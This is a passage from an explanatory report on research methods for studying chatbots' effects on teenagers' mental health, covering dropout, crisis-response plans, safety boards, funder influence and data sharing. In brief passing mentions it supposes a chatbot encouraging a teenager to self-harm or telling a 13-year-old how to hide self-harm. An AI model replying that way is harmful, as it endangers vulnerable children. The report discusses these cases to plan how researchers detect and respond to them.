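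Both methods rely on what people said before they left. Suppose the teenagers who feel worst on the day ignore the survey, so that 24 of the 50 in the table's first row are depressed instead of 30. Weighting then gives an estimate of 19.5%, which is better than the unweighted 15.9% but still below the true 22.5%. The completed questionnaires would not reveal the error. Monthly checks reduce the error, because the last answer before someone leaves is then a few weeks old instead of six months old.

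Researchers can also test how wrong their assumptions about missing participants would have to be to change the conclusion. A fifth of the confiders in the table are missing, so if those teenagers scored one point higher on the depression questionnaire than predicted, the average for all confiders would rise by 0.2 points. If the estimated difference from other teenagers is 0.6 points, the missing confiders would have to score two points worse than predicted for the difference to reach the one-point threshold. An error that large is quite possible if they have had a few months of low mood.

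The most direct remedy is to follow up with some of the people who dropped out. The team could pick 20 of the 80 missing confiders at random, phone and write to them, and offer a higher payment for a two-minute survey. If nearly all of them answer, each can represent four of the missing confiders, and the researchers will have measured the dropouts' mood instead of guessing it.

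## Responding to harm while the study runs

A team that asks thousands of teenagers about their mood every month will learn that some are in danger. The 14-year-old from the first section might report on a Friday evening that she has thought about killing herself, or donate a chat in which she told ChatGPT how she would do it. The researchers may then know she is at risk when her parents and friends don't.

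### The Kennedy Krieger case

The best-known ruling on what researchers owe a child in a hazardous setting concerns a study of lead paint. From 1993 to 1999, the Kennedy Krieger Institute, a research organisation in Baltimore, studied whether cheap, partial repairs could keep lead dust down in old rental houses. It encouraged landlords to rent to families with young children, and regularly tested the dust and the children's blood.

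The Court of Appeals of Maryland's ruling in *Grimes v. Kennedy Krieger Institute, Inc.* (2001) describes what happened to Ericka Grimes. In March 1993, when she was nine months old, the institute took dust samples from her home that showed "hot spots" of lead. Her blood lead was normal in April, at under 9 micrograms per decilitre, but by September it had reached 32. The institute told her mother about each blood result within two weeks, but didn't tell her about the hot spots until 16 December, because dust samples typically took months to process.

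Her mother sued, and a lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the institute had no legal duty to warn her. The Court of Appeals, which was then the state's highest court, disagreed. It held that researchers normally have a "special relationship" with the people they study and must inform them "completely and promptly" of hazards. It sent the case back without deciding whether the institute had been negligent. One judge, Irma Raker, accepted the duty to warn but objected that the majority had condemned the whole study based on limited evidence. In *Kennedy Krieger Inst., Inc. v. Partlow* (2018), the same court extended the duty to a five-year-old who lived in one of the houses but was too old to join the study with her sister.

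In the 2001 opinion, the court also said that parents can't consent to research that offers their child no treatment and carries "any risk" to health. That would rule out most studies of children, but the court later explained that it meant any risk beyond a minimal one.

These rulings are binding only in Maryland. One important difference from the lead study is that a chatbot cohort's team doesn't choose anyone's chatbot, whereas Kennedy Krieger decided how thorough the repairs to many of the houses would be. But in both cases the researchers can detect a danger that the family can't see, and they have a motive to say nothing. The court pointed out that people who learn of a hazard may leave a study and spoil its results. If the team calls the girl's mother, she may take the chatbot away, and the study will lose one of its few heavy users.

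Researchers who intend to step in if they find harm should say so publicly before they recruit anyone. Barrett (2009), in *DOUBLE PROTECTION*, describes CHEERS, a US study of children's exposure to pesticides at home. In January 2005, the Environmental Working Group, a nonprofit, accused the study's organisers of planning to "stand by and simply observe". The investigators did plan to warn parents about dangerous pesticide levels, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*, and an internal review confirmed that the study required them to intervene. The Environmental Protection Agency still cancelled the study that April because of the controversy.

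### Building a response plan

Nock, Kleiman and colleagues (2020) give the most useful general guidance in *Consensus Statement on Ethical & Safety Practices for Conducting Digital Monitoring Studies*. They surveyed a panel of scientists, clinicians, ethicists, lawyers and people with experience of suicidal thoughts. The panel agreed that a team should check answers at least every weekday and respond within 12 hours to anyone at imminent risk. If a high-risk adolescent doesn't reply, the team should call a parent. The panel couldn't agree on how to define levels of risk, but it agreed that teams should ask how much the person wants to die and whether they intend to act, have a plan and have the means.

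A team could meet both time limits and still be far too slow, because the 12 hours start only when the team learns of the risk. If the girl answers at 6pm on Friday and nobody looks until 9am on Monday, her answer goes unread for 63 hours.

The simplest remedy is to send the questions when staff are available to respond. In *Smartphone-Measured Sleep Health Risk Factors Detect Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors Among Adolescents*, Kirshenbaum, Pagliaccio and colleagues (2026) asked about suicidal thoughts through a phone app at 9am every Wednesday. Participants had until 5pm to answer, so clinical staff could call them the same day. In *Who and what retrospective risk assessments miss*, by contrast, the last of five daily surveys arrived at 10pm. A study of schoolchildren could send its monthly check at 4pm on a day between Monday and Thursday, with answers due by 8pm and staff on duty until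 10pm.

Published thresholds also vary. The table includes the smartphone survey of LGBTQ+ young people mentioned earlier and two other studies. Patel, Kearns and colleagues (2024), in *Anhedonia Links Sleep Problems and Suicidal Thoughts*, followed 48 adolescents for four weeks after acute psychiatric care. *Effects of frequent assessments on the severity of suicidal thoughts* describes the fastest of the four systems, which was run in China.

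| Study | What triggers contact | Who responds, and how fast |
|---|---|---|
| Kirshenbaum and colleagues | Suicidal thoughts "often" or "all of the time" in the past week, or an attempt | Clinical staff, the same day |
| Patel and colleagues | A very intense desire to die, with either strong intent or doubt about staying safe. Any plan or attempt. | The lead researcher, after twice-daily reviews |
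| *Development, feasibility, and acceptability of a smartphone-based ecological momentary assessment* | An urge to kill oneself of 9 or 10 out of 10 | Staff with master's degrees, within 12 hours. They tell an emergency contact if they can't reach the participant within two hours of trying. |
| *Effects of frequent assessments* | Suicidal thoughts above 4 on a scale from 0 to 6, or any self-harm | Trained master's students, within 15 minutes. They call the parents if there is no reply after 15 minutes. |

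All four thresholds come from studies that set out to recruit young people at risk or paid particular attention to suicidal thoughts. A study of ordinary teenagers can use a lower threshold because fewer of them will reach it. Kleiman, who helped lead the consensus statement, suggests in a set of slides that a team can set a threshold for reviewing an answer, then decide after the review whether to act. He also notes that people seem more likely to answer a text than a call.

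The last question of the PHQ-9, the depression questionnaire in the target trial, is about thoughts of being better off dead or of hurting oneself. It doesn't distinguish a passing thought from an intention, so researchers should immediately ask anyone who reports such thoughts the panel's four questions. They could avoid this problem by using the PHQ-8, which omits the question, but they would then miss teenagers who were willing to tell them about these thoughts.

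The following plan would suit a chatbot cohort.

| What the team learns | What it does for the child | Whom it tells |
|---|---|---|
| Low mood without suicidal thoughts | Shows sources of help on the screen | Nobody |
| Suicidal thoughts without intent, a plan or a recent attempt | Shows sources of help, and a trained staff member writes personally by the next day | Nobody at first. Staff encourage the child to talk to a parent. |
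| Intent, a plan or an attempt in the past month | A clinician calls within two hours | A parent, after explaining this to the child. If the child can't be reached within two hours, the team calls the parent. |
| Immediate danger | The clinician stays on the phone | Emergency services and a parent |
| Abuse, or a threat from someone else | The team's child protection lead calls the same day | Child protection services, where the law or the child's safety requires it |

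Some teams involve parents before a teenager's risk is high. In *A protocol for the Teen Bugs study*, staff also tell a caregiver when the risk is moderate. That may prevent a crisis, but it also gives teenagers more reason to hide their thoughts.

The study needs a separate procedure for abuse, because the parent staff would normally call may be the abuser. The trial protocol *School-based group interpersonal therapy for adolescents with depression in Nepal* has one procedure for suicidal thoughts and another for abuse that can end in a referral to the local authorities. Laws on who must report abuse vary, so the team should get legal advice before the first survey.

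People who respond to harm need training. Kirshenbaum and colleagues trained their interviewers for about 50 hours and had a licensed clinical psychologist supervise them. Responders also need to know whom to call. The eSafety Commissioner receives survey answers without names, and the survey panel companies keep the names. This protects privacy, but a team that works this way needs someone on duty who can match a participant's code to a phone number.

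The consent form should describe the plan, including how often staff check the answers and what they will tell others. Nearly all of Nock and colleagues' experts also wanted participants to know that technology can fail, and that a worrying answer won't automatically put them in hospital. The last point may matter most to a teenager deciding whether to answer honestly.

### What an automatic screen finds and misses

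Suppose 2% of a cohort of 3,000 children are at serious risk in a given month. Software screens their answers and flags 80% of those at risk, while correctly clearing 95% of the others.

| | At risk | Not at risk | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 48 | 147 | 195 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 2,793 | 2,805 |
| All | 60 | 2,940 | 3,000 |

Only a quarter of the flagged children are at risk. If it takes 40 minutes to review each flag and contact the child, 195 flags take 130 hours a month, which is nearly a full-time job. If the whole cohort answered on the same day, all the work would fall on one evening. Spreading the responses over 16 evenings reduces this to about 12 flags an evening, which two people can handle in four hours with a clinician on call.

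Actual workloads vary widely. In one four-week study described in *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of such research, the team contacted 32% of its adolescent participants. In another, fewer than 1% of answers required contact. A pilot with a few hundred children would give a better estimate than either.

If staff called parents as soon as the software flagged a child, 147 families would get a false alarm every month. If the errors were random, 46% of the children who were never at risk would be falsely flagged at least once within a year (1 − 0.95¹²). The true share would probably be lower, because the same children would tend to be flagged repeatedly. Even one call could lead a frightened mother to search her daughter's phone, and the girl may then answer "never" to every later question about suicide. Staff should therefore contact the child first, and call a parent only after a person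 has confirmed the danger.

Follow-up questions reduce false alarms. Suppose they clear 90% of the children flagged by mistake, but also 10% of those really at risk. Staff then have to call 58 children instead of 195, but the number of at-risk children missed rises from 12 to 17. The plan therefore sends a personal message even to children whose follow-up answers suggest no immediate danger.

Some of the 12 children the screen misses will have hidden their thoughts, and others may have felt better on the day they were screened. The calculation also assumes that everyone answers. If only 70% do, the software catches about 34 of the 60 children at risk and misses 26. Even 70% may be optimistic, since participants in Kirshenbaum and colleagues' study completed only about 38% of their weekly surveys.

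Spot checks won't reliably find the missed children either. They make up 0.4% of the children the software didn't flag, so interviewing 100 unflagged children at random would probably find none of them. The team should instead show every child sources of help after every survey, and tell families clearly that the study can't keep anyone safe. All of Nock and colleagues' experts agreed that participants should hear this before they join.

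### Watching and helping

When researchers help a child, they change what they are studying. If a researcher's call leads a girl who confides in a chatbot to see a counsellor, nobody will know what another six months of confiding in it would have done to her. The call may also affect her later answers. *Opening the Black Box of Daily Life in Nonsuicidal Self-injury Research* warns that contacting participants every time they report self-harm would defeat the purpose of a study of self-harm, and might discourage them from reporting it.

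Some researchers have chosen not to intervene in real time. *SIMON*, a protocol for predicting suicidal thoughts with a phone app, explains that there is no agreed definition of acute risk and that phones upload answers only over Wi-Fi. Participants are instead shown helpline numbers several times during the four weeks.

Failing to respond to reports of serious danger is hard to defend in a study of children, because a child's safety then matters more than complete data. Even if researchers are unsure where to set the threshold for stepping in, they should respond to a girl who reports a suicide plan. They can choose an app that doesn't depend on Wi-Fi, so that a lost connection doesn't delay her report.

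If a teenager in the study is lonely and talks to a chatbot every night but is not in danger, the team should not intervene. Otherwise the study becomes a treatment programme, and its results no longer apply to teenagers outside it. For the same reason, staff who call about a danger should discuss only her safety and not advise her to give up the chatbot, unless the chatbot is part of the danger, for example because it encouraged her to hurt herself.

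The team also has to watch users and non-users equally closely. If it screens donated chats as well as questionnaires, it will notice more crises among chatbot users, who will then get more help. That extra help would make chatbots look safer than they are. The team can't ignore what it finds in the chats, but it should record separately which children it would have called from the questionnaire alone.

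### Including interventions in the analysis

For each flag, the team should record what triggered it, when the answer arrived, when someone read it, who made contact and what they did. The next survey should ask whether the child has since started treatment or stopped using the chatbot, and whether the family has received a warning from an AI company, such as those parents can get through ChatGPT for Teens. In *Characterizing proximal risk for depressive symptoms and suicidal ideation*, a protocol for a study of adolescents and cannabis, researchers record any significant rise in depressive symptoms or suicidal thoughts as an adverse event and monitor it until it resolves.

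The main analysis should include every child, whether or not the team intervened. Leaving out those who got help would remove many of the unhappiest teenagers. Adjusting for help as if it were a confounder would also be a mistake, because the chatbot may have caused the distress that led the team to intervene.

Including everyone still understates the harm a little. Suppose the team calls 10% of the teenagers who confide in chatbots and 4% of the others, and a call lowers a teenager's later depression score by three points on average. The calls then lower the confiders' average by 0.30 points and the others' by 0.12, so a true difference of 1.00 point appears as 0.82. Researchers can repeat this calculation with effects between zero and five points to check whether their conclusion still holds. They can't use the weighting described for dropouts, because everyone above the threshold gets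 a call, so there are no similar teenagers without a call to represent them.

The distortion is worse for suicide attempts, since the calls are meant to prevent them. A better outcome measure for the analysis is the first time a child reaches the threshold on the questionnaire, because that happens before anyone has intervened.

Researchers can also learn which milder responses help. *The Detection of Acute Risk of Self-injury Project* randomly assigns people who report a strong urge to harm themselves to see either standard sources of help or ones they chose earlier. Nobody goes without support, and the team can compare how people feel afterwards.

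### Chats that nobody reads for months

A donated chat history can contain six months of conversations. If a girl described a suicide plan in March, donated the file in September and nobody read it until January, the team would have held evidence of the danger for four months without knowing. The delay would resemble the slow dust results in the Kennedy Krieger study, and not having read the file would be a poor excuse to give her parents.

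The team should screen each file for danger on the day it arrives, before anyone codes it for research. Staff should read the flagged passages by the next working day, starting with the most recent. A message from March doesn't show how a participant feels in September, so staff also need the participant's current questionnaire answers. Conversation coding is prone to errors, especially with rare themes, so a person has to confirm each flag before anyone calls about it.

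A program on a participant's own device could run the same screen on her chats before she sends them, and show her sources of help if it finds something worrying. This is faster and more private, but the team won't know about the danger unless she agrees to share the result. If a team can't check chats promptly, it should collect only counts or labels from them. A warning on the consent form that chats may go unread for weeks is honest, but it doesn't justify leaving a known backlog.

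### Safety monitoring boards and stopping a trial

A safety monitoring board is a group of independent experts who review a study's data while it runs and can recommend changing or stopping it. In a trial, they can compare the groups' results before the researchers see them. Nock and colleagues' panel disagreed about whether studies that only monitor people need a board. About a fifth wanted one for every such study, nearly half wanted one only when researchers recruit people because they are at high risk, and the rest thought a board was unnecessary.

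A large cohort study of chatbot use should have an independent safety monitoring board, because chats may reveal dangers that nobody planned for. The ABCD study is a good precedent. It has both an internal ethics and medical group and an independent safety monitoring board, as Brown, Jernigan and colleagues explain in *Response to ‘Every neuroscience lab needs an ethicist’*. The board should include a statistician, a child protection specialist and someone experienced in managing suicide risk.

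In a trial that blocks chatbots at night, the first rule should be that any teenager who becomes seriously distressed without the chatbot gets it back immediately. The researchers should still analyse her results with those of the group she was randomly assigned to.

The board also needs rules for stopping the whole trial, written before it begins. Suppose that halfway through, 12 of the 500 teenagers with the night-time block have gone to hospital after harming themselves, compared with 4 of the 500 without it. If the block had no effect, a split at least this unfavourable to it would occur by chance about 4% of the time. But the board will look at the data more than once, and each look is another opportunity for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced reviews and the usual 5% test at each, about 14% of trials of a block with no effect would produce a statistically significant difference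 at some point.

A common rule is to end a trial early for benefit only if the evidence is very strong, such as a p-value below 0.001. The board should accept weaker evidence of harm, because continuing a harmful trial may injure children, which is worse than wasting money by ending a harmless one. If one group had 12 cases of harm and the other had 4, the board could pause the trial and examine each case. It should end the trial if most of the 12 had sought help from a chatbot at night and found it blocked.

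A six-week trial can end before a board that meets every three months sees any data. The team should send the board's chair a report of every serious event within a day. It could also start with 100 teenagers and recruit the rest only after the board has reviewed data from their first two weeks.

### When a cohort finds an early danger signal

If the team running a cohort study finds a danger, it has to warn people. Stopping the study doesn't protect its members, because they will go on using the same chatbots with nobody monitoring them. Under the Maryland ruling, the team's duty is to warn the participants, but other children who use the chatbot need the warning just as much.

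A single chat may be enough reason for the research team to act. If a chatbot gives a 13-year-old instructions for hiding self-harm, the team doesn't need statistics to show that this is dangerous. The team should help the child, try to reproduce the reply with scripted messages, and notify the company and the regulator within days, without identifying the child.

Changes in averages require more caution. Suppose 8 of 200 teenagers who confide in a chatbot normally report suicidal thoughts in a month, and after a model update the number rises to 16. Chance alone would produce 16 or more in about 0.7% of months. But a team that tracks 20 outcomes for a year makes 240 such comparisons, so it should expect one or two results this unlikely by chance. The team can check whether the rise also appears among non-users, whether the chatbot's replies to the scripted messages have changed, and whether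 the next group of monthly answers shows the same pattern.

The board should decide within two or three weeks whether to issue a warning, and any warning should state how uncertain the evidence is. Journal publication could take more than a year, and by then the company may have replaced the model and the teenagers who used it will already have been exposed. The study protocol should therefore let the team warn families before publication, and any data agreement with a company should guarantee the same right.

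## Funding, independence and publication

A study that follows teenagers for years is expensive, and AI companies have both the money to fund it and an interest in the results. A company that pays for research can change what the public learns from it without altering the data.

### How funders influence results

The best evidence on how funding affects results comes from medicine. In a 2017 review of drug and medical device studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to report favourable results, although they scored no worse on standard checks of quality. Part of the gap may arise without bias, because companies tend to sponsor trials of products that already look promising. The rest probably comes from choices about what to study, what to compare it with and what to publish.

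A chatbot company could pay ten teams to test whether its flashcards help with revision and none to test whether confiding in the chatbot makes children lonelier. Even if all ten did honest work, parents would hear mostly good news.

The choice of measure matters too. In *Plaintiffs’ Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants’ Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), American school districts suing Meta and other social media companies contrast two of Meta's figures on suicide and self-harm content. A public report put such content at no more than 0.05%, while an internal survey put exposure to it at 6.7%. The districts call the public figure misleading, but both could be accurate. If 0.05% of the posts people see break the rules, someone who sees 139 posts has a 6.7% chance of coming across at least one:

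1 − 0.9995¹³⁹ ≈ 0.067

Deadlines also limit what researchers can find. A funder that wants results within a year will get surveys and short trials, and a harm that takes three years to develop won't appear in them.

A company that controls access to its systems has influence over a study even if it pays the researchers nothing. UTS's *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026) describes a study in which 12 of the 30 authors were current or former Meta employees and every measurement ran through Meta's systems. The lead academics took no money from Meta and had the final say over the text. The project's independent evaluator still called the arrangement "independence by permission" and warned against using it as a model.

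A funder can do the most damage at the publication stage. Suppose a company funds five equally large studies, which find that its chatbot changes loneliness by −0.04, 0.02, 0.08, 0.14 and 0.20 SD, an average rise of 0.08 SD. If the two teams that found the largest increases never publish, the average of the published results is only 0.02 SD, even though each of those results is correct.

A company that funds research can influence its conclusions without threatening anyone. For example, a professor may soften a conclusion because the company will decide on the next grant in May and the professor's assistants have contracts that end in June.

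### OpenAI's $5 million programme

On 8 September 2026, three weeks after launching ChatGPT for Teens, OpenAI invited applications for research on how generative AI affects 13-to-17-year-olds. It offered $5 million in total, with up to $1 million per project. The company, rather than the related nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, funds and runs the programme.

The safeguards for minors are sensible. Applicants have to explain their ethics review and how they will obtain consent and assent, protect privacy, and respond if a teenager discloses harm. They also have to list the team's clinical or child protection expertise. OpenAI accepts that projects collecting sensitive information may need more time.

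One of the ten criteria for judging proposals is independence, which OpenAI defines as the ability to produce trustworthy findings whether or not they favour AI companies. Applicants must disclose their financial conflicts. But a panel of "internal experts and advisors" applies the criterion, and SmarterArticles points out that the programme has no named outside chair and publishes no weights for the criteria. Applicants therefore can't tell how much independence counts towards their score.

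Another criterion is how well a project adds to existing evidence and complements OpenAI's internal research agenda. This could help prevent duplication, but the call doesn't set out the agenda, so outsiders can't tell whether a project scored badly because OpenAI was already studying the question or because it preferred that nobody study it.

OpenAI may also give preference to research involving ChatGPT. This is defensible, since ChatGPT is the chatbot teenagers use most, and a company should pay to study its own product before its competitors'. But it makes the programme a less likely source of money for research on dedicated companion apps. OpenAI doesn't promise researchers any of its data in the call, so a team studying ChatGPT would still need donated chats or a legal request.

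OpenAI's grantees must submit an interim update in the first quarter of 2027, with early findings "where appropriate". OpenAI promised decisions by 13 November, which leaves at most 20 weeks before the update is due, and ethics review could take about eight of them. A cohort study could still fit this timetable, because OpenAI sets no final deadline and a team could report only that recruitment is on schedule. SmarterArticles therefore goes a little too far in concluding that the timetable isn't one for a cohort study.

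A team would be wise to do exactly that. Suppose it has surveyed 400 teenagers by March, 80 of whom confide in a chatbot, and the true difference in loneliness between them and the others is 0.10 SD. The standard error of the estimate is

√(1/80 + 1/320) = 0.125 SD

so there is about a 21% chance that the early result will point in the wrong direction. OpenAI would also have seen it before anyone else.

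Every project must give OpenAI a final report. The call doesn't require preregistration or publication, though OpenAI "strongly" encourages publication. Nothing in the call lets OpenAI block or delay a paper, but grantees may have to sign an agreement whose terms the call doesn't include. Researchers should read that agreement before deciding whether to accept the money.

OpenAI has since endorsed better terms elsewhere. In November, its *Supporting research on AI and children's safety* pledged $2 million to a research network connected with the Paris Peace Forum. Under the network's charter, research teams control their conclusions, and findings will be published even if they are negative or inconclusive.

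As of early December 2026, OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced which projects it chose under the $5 million programme. It has named grantees before, for example in *Advancing youth safety and wellbeing in EMEA*, which introduced the first recipients of a separate grant for Europe, the Middle East and Africa. A public list matters because people can only notice that a study was never published if they know it existed.

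### Whether to take the money

The main argument for accepting company funding is speed. OpenAI promised a decision within six weeks of its application deadline, whereas winning a public grant can take more than a year. It is also fair for a company to pay to find out whether its product harms children. If researchers refuse the money on principle, the company will still do research, but only its own staff will see the data.

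Opponents of company funding can point to medical evidence that sponsored studies tend to favour the sponsor. They can also argue that the damage extends beyond any single study, because if most specialists in teenagers and chatbots have had money from OpenAI, journals and regulators will struggle to find a knowledgeable reviewer who hasn't. And a grantee who finds no harm may not be believed, however good the study is.

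The sums are also small for this kind of work. The UK government study put the cost of a large trial at up to £4 million, so the entire programme would pay for about one. OpenAI limits overheads to 10%, so universities may have to cover part of their remaining overheads themselves.

Company funding suits short, separate projects, such as testing a questionnaire or a data donation program, if the contract protects the researchers' right to publish. A cohort study shouldn't rely on company funding for its main surveys, because the company could decline to renew the grant just as the study starts to produce useful results.

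It would be better for companies to pay into a fund that someone else controls. The Health Effects Institute in Boston has worked this way since 1980. It studies air pollution with money from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry, and neither funder decides which results it publishes. Meta's 2026 settlement with American states may create something similar. Platformer reports that the settlement provides for an independent foundation to research social media and wellbeing, and that Meta will supply it with data from users who consent. The foundation's independence will depend largely on who appoints its board and whether Meta can refuse a request for data.

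### Meta's unpublished study

The school districts' lawsuit also concerns a study called Project Mercury. According to Insurance Journal's *Meta Buried ‘Causal’ Evidence of Social Media Harm, Court Filings Allege* (2025), Meta worked with the survey firm Nielsen in 2020 to measure the effects of deactivating Facebook. An earlier version of the story, Reuters' *Meta shut down internal research into mental health effects of Facebook, Instagram* (2025), says the project also covered Instagram. According to Meta documents quoted in the filing, people who stopped using Facebook for a week felt less depressed, anxious and lonely, and compared themselves less with others.

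The filing alleges that Meta then ended the project, kept the results to itself and told Congress it couldn't quantify whether its products harmed teenage girls. Internally, Meta said that the "existing media narrative" about the company had tainted the findings. One staff researcher disagreed and wrote that the study did show a causal effect on social comparison. Another worried that silence would resemble the tobacco industry's behaviour.

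Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the company stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawsuit relies on cherry-picked quotes. *Allegations against Meta*, by Morris, quotes Stone's fuller explanation that people who believed Facebook was bad for them felt better when they stopped using it. On this view, the study measured their expectations.

Participants' expectations are a serious problem for studies that ask people to give up Facebook, because nobody can give it up without knowing it. Researchers can partly test for this by asking people what they expect before assigning them to groups. If only those who expected to feel better did so, expectations may be the cause. But the results would look the same if those people were right that Facebook was making them miserable. Recorded outcomes, such as hours of sleep, depend less on expectations.

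The objection doesn't explain why Meta kept the study private, because other researchers have published deactivation studies with the same weakness. Hunt Allcott and colleagues reported in 2020 that giving up Facebook for four weeks raised wellbeing by about 0.09 standard deviations, and readers could judge how much of that came from participants' expectations. Press accounts of Project Mercury give neither the size of the improvement nor the number of participants, so outsiders can't compare the two studies' results.

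Platformer reports that Meta cut back sharply on internal research and data sharing after Frances Haugen, a former employee, released internal documents in 2021. A company that expects its own studies to be used as evidence in court has a reason to stop doing them, so a funder outside the company has to pay for some of this work.

### Pressure from campaigners

Researchers can also face pressure to find harm. The AI Psychological Research Coalition held its first conference on 19 and 20 October 2026 at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to SmarterArticles' *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (2026), the organisers expected more than 75 academics from 45 universities and placed them in working groups with campaigners, policy specialists, journalists and funders. *New org weighs AI's impact on mental health* (Chatterjee, 2026) also lists lawyers and parents.

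One partner was the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI. Its representative, Dalia Hashad, told the conference, "We are in a public health emergency." Some teenagers have come to serious harm after talking to chatbots, but no longitudinal study yet shows how chatbots affect teenagers on average. A researcher who has agreed that there is an emergency will find it awkward to publish a finding of little or no effect.

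The coalition's original name implied that AI causes psychological harm, which is part of what the research is meant to find out. It was called the AI Psychological Harms Research Coalition when Fairplay (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns to protect children from technology companies, announced its launch in February. It has since become the AI Psychological Research Coalition, but the full title of its *Landmark Conference Sets Shared Research and Policy Agenda* (2026) still says the agenda will address "AI's Psychological Harms". Setting research and policy agendas at the same meeting makes it harder to keep the policy agenda from influencing the research agenda.

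In its announcement, Fairplay also invited adults to submit stories if they or someone they knew had changed significantly after prolonged use of AI. Like the incident reports described earlier, these stories can help researchers decide what to measure, but they can't show how common a harm is.

People can present the same sound data in ways that support opposing positions. Mitch Prinstein, a psychologist who helped organize the conference, has surveyed more than 2,000 middle school pupils, and roughly two to four in every classroom said they would rather interact with an AI than with another child. In a class of 25, that is 8–16%. A campaigner could say that up to four children in every class prefer AI, while a company could say that at least 84% of children don't.

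The same rules should apply to campaigners and companies. Campaigners have less power over research, since they can't withhold a product's records or rewrite its code, and they noticed some dangers before most academics did. Researchers should still disclose campaign grants, board memberships and paid work as expert witnesses, just as they disclose company money. Campaigners can propose questions, but they shouldn't choose the main outcome or see the results early.

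### What each protection prevents

| Protection | What it prevents | What it doesn't prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Contractual right to publish | A funder blocking or delaying bad news | Researchers keeping quiet in the hope of another grant |
| Preregistration | Choosing the outcome or analysis after seeing the data, if somebody checks | A badly chosen question, or results that never appear |
| Journal acceptance before the results are known | A journal rejecting a study because it found nothing | Weak measures, or a company withdrawing its data halfway |
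| Outside analysts | Mistakes and one-sided analysis | Faults in how the team collected the data |
| Young advisers | Questions that teenagers misunderstand or find absurd | Statistical errors and pressure from funders |
| Joint studies by researchers who disagree | A design that favours one side | Mistakes that both sides make |
| Secure data sharing | Results that nobody else can check | Gaps in what the team collected |

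A publication clause should say that the researchers may publish any result without the funder's approval. The funder can have 30 days to read the manuscript and point out errors, personal data or genuine security risks, but silence or disagreement must not delay publication. The researchers should keep the right to publish if the funder ends the contract early. Paying the whole grant to the university at the start would prevent the funder from stopping the study by withholding the next instalment.

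Preregistration seems to change results a great deal. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin reviewed large American heart disease trials. Of the 30 published before 2000, when registration became compulsory, 17 found a significant benefit, compared with 2 of the 25 published later. Other things changed in those years too, so registration may not explain the whole drop. Registration also works only if people check the published results against the registered plan. When Ben Goldacre's team did this for 67 trials in leading medical journals, they found that only nine had reported their outcomes correctly.

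Researchers running a cohort study will have seen data from earlier waves before they plan a new analysis, so they should state in the registration which data they have already examined. They should also state what they will do if a company replaces its model between waves. Otherwise, they will be free to use the data from before or after the update, whichever gives the more interesting result.

In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and promises to publish the study whatever the results. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 44% of registered reports in psychology supported their first hypothesis, compared with 96% of ordinary papers. Researchers may use registered reports for riskier ideas, but that probably doesn't account for the whole difference.

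One outside analyst may not be enough. In 2018, Raphael Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 teams the same data and asked whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine didn't. Researchers running a chatbot cohort could give two or three teams the study's main question and data, then publish all their answers together.

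Researchers who disagree can settle some disputes by running a joint study when reanalysis can't. Daniel Kahneman had found that happiness stops rising above a certain income, and Matthew Killingsworth had found that it keeps rising. Working with Barbara Mellers as a neutral third party, they reported in 2023 that happiness levels off only among the unhappiest people. In a chatbot study, a researcher who expects harm and one who doesn't could sign the same protocol, agree on the one-point threshold for depression, and write down beforehand which result would change their minds.

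OpenAI's grant programme welcomes teenagers' involvement in designing studies but doesn't require it. In October, the company announced its own teen AI council in *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. A research team should recruit separate teenage advisers, including some who dislike chatbots and some who rely on them, and let them publish their own comments on the results.

### Sharing data on children

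Other researchers can't check a result without the data, but removing names doesn't make a cohort anonymous. Suppose a cohort has 3,000 members in 30 schools. School, sex and month of birth divide them into 720 groups of about four. Adding whether each child has an older sibling and whether they have a younger one makes 2,880 groups, with about one child in each. A classmate who knew these facts about a 14-year-old girl in the cohort could find her depression scores.

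The team can publish its questionnaires, analysis code and summary tables. It can also release synthetic data, which software generates to resemble the real answers without copying any child's record. Outsiders can test their code on synthetic data, but they need the real data to confirm a finding. The team should therefore let approved researchers use the real questionnaire answers in a secure environment like the one described for company records. Chats should never leave that environment, partly because the team can't delete a participant's conversations on request once copies exist elsewhere.

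If outside analysts may read participants' chats, the consent form has to allow it. The sample explanation for a 13-year-old says that a few trained people on the team will read some of the chats, so it must also mention any outside analysts who may read them.

Secure data sharing has worked in a bitter dispute before. In the 1990s, industry groups challenged a Harvard study that linked air pollution to earlier deaths. The researchers had promised participants confidentiality, so the Health Effects Institute chose an outside team to reanalyse the records in private. In 2000, that team largely confirmed the findings.

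Lawyers may also want the data, since families and states are suing chatbot companies. In the United States, a Certificate of Confidentiality from the National Institutes of Health lets researchers refuse court demands for information that could identify participants. Teams without federal funding can apply for one. The certificate doesn't bind courts abroad or cover results that don't identify anyone.

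### Publishing before the product changes

The Meta-backed study that UTS criticised covered social media in 2020. UTS was discussing the study's findings in July 2026, after Meta had changed how it handles misinformation. Researchers studying chatbots have even less time before the product changes. OpenAI added a college planner, flashcards and quizzes to ChatGPT for Teens seven weeks after launching it.

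Several of the protections make this worse. A journal may take months to review a registered report, whereas Character.AI gave 27 days' notice of its ban. The team can get round this by writing the plan before it knows what the change will be. For example, the plan could commit the team to comparing the depression scores of under-18s with those of 18- and 19-year-olds three and twelve months after any major chatbot removes a feature for under-18s. A journal could accept that plan once, and the team could then use it for each new event. Researchers already publish plans for large trials in advance. A 2025 paper listed under NYU CSMaP's *Deactivation Experiment* sets out a worldwide trial of reducing social media use, after pilots with 894 people in three countries.

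The team can publish simple facts, such as how many teenagers confide in each chatbot, within weeks of a wave. Estimates of cause and effect need more care. The team could set a publication date for each estimate in advance, such as four months after the wave closes, have an outside statistician rerun the code, and post the paper online while a journal reviews it. Setting the date in advance stops researchers from rushing out alarming results and delaying dull ones. Each paper's summary should list the model versions and months the paper covers, so that ministers and parents see them.

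## Three complete study plans with costs and limits

The three plans below are examples for a British university team that already has funding and applies for ethical approval in January 2027. Sample sizes, response rates and prices are assumptions unless a source is named, and a real team should replace them with figures from a pilot. Each smallest detectable effect assumes 80% power.

### Plan 1: adding AI to an existing cohort

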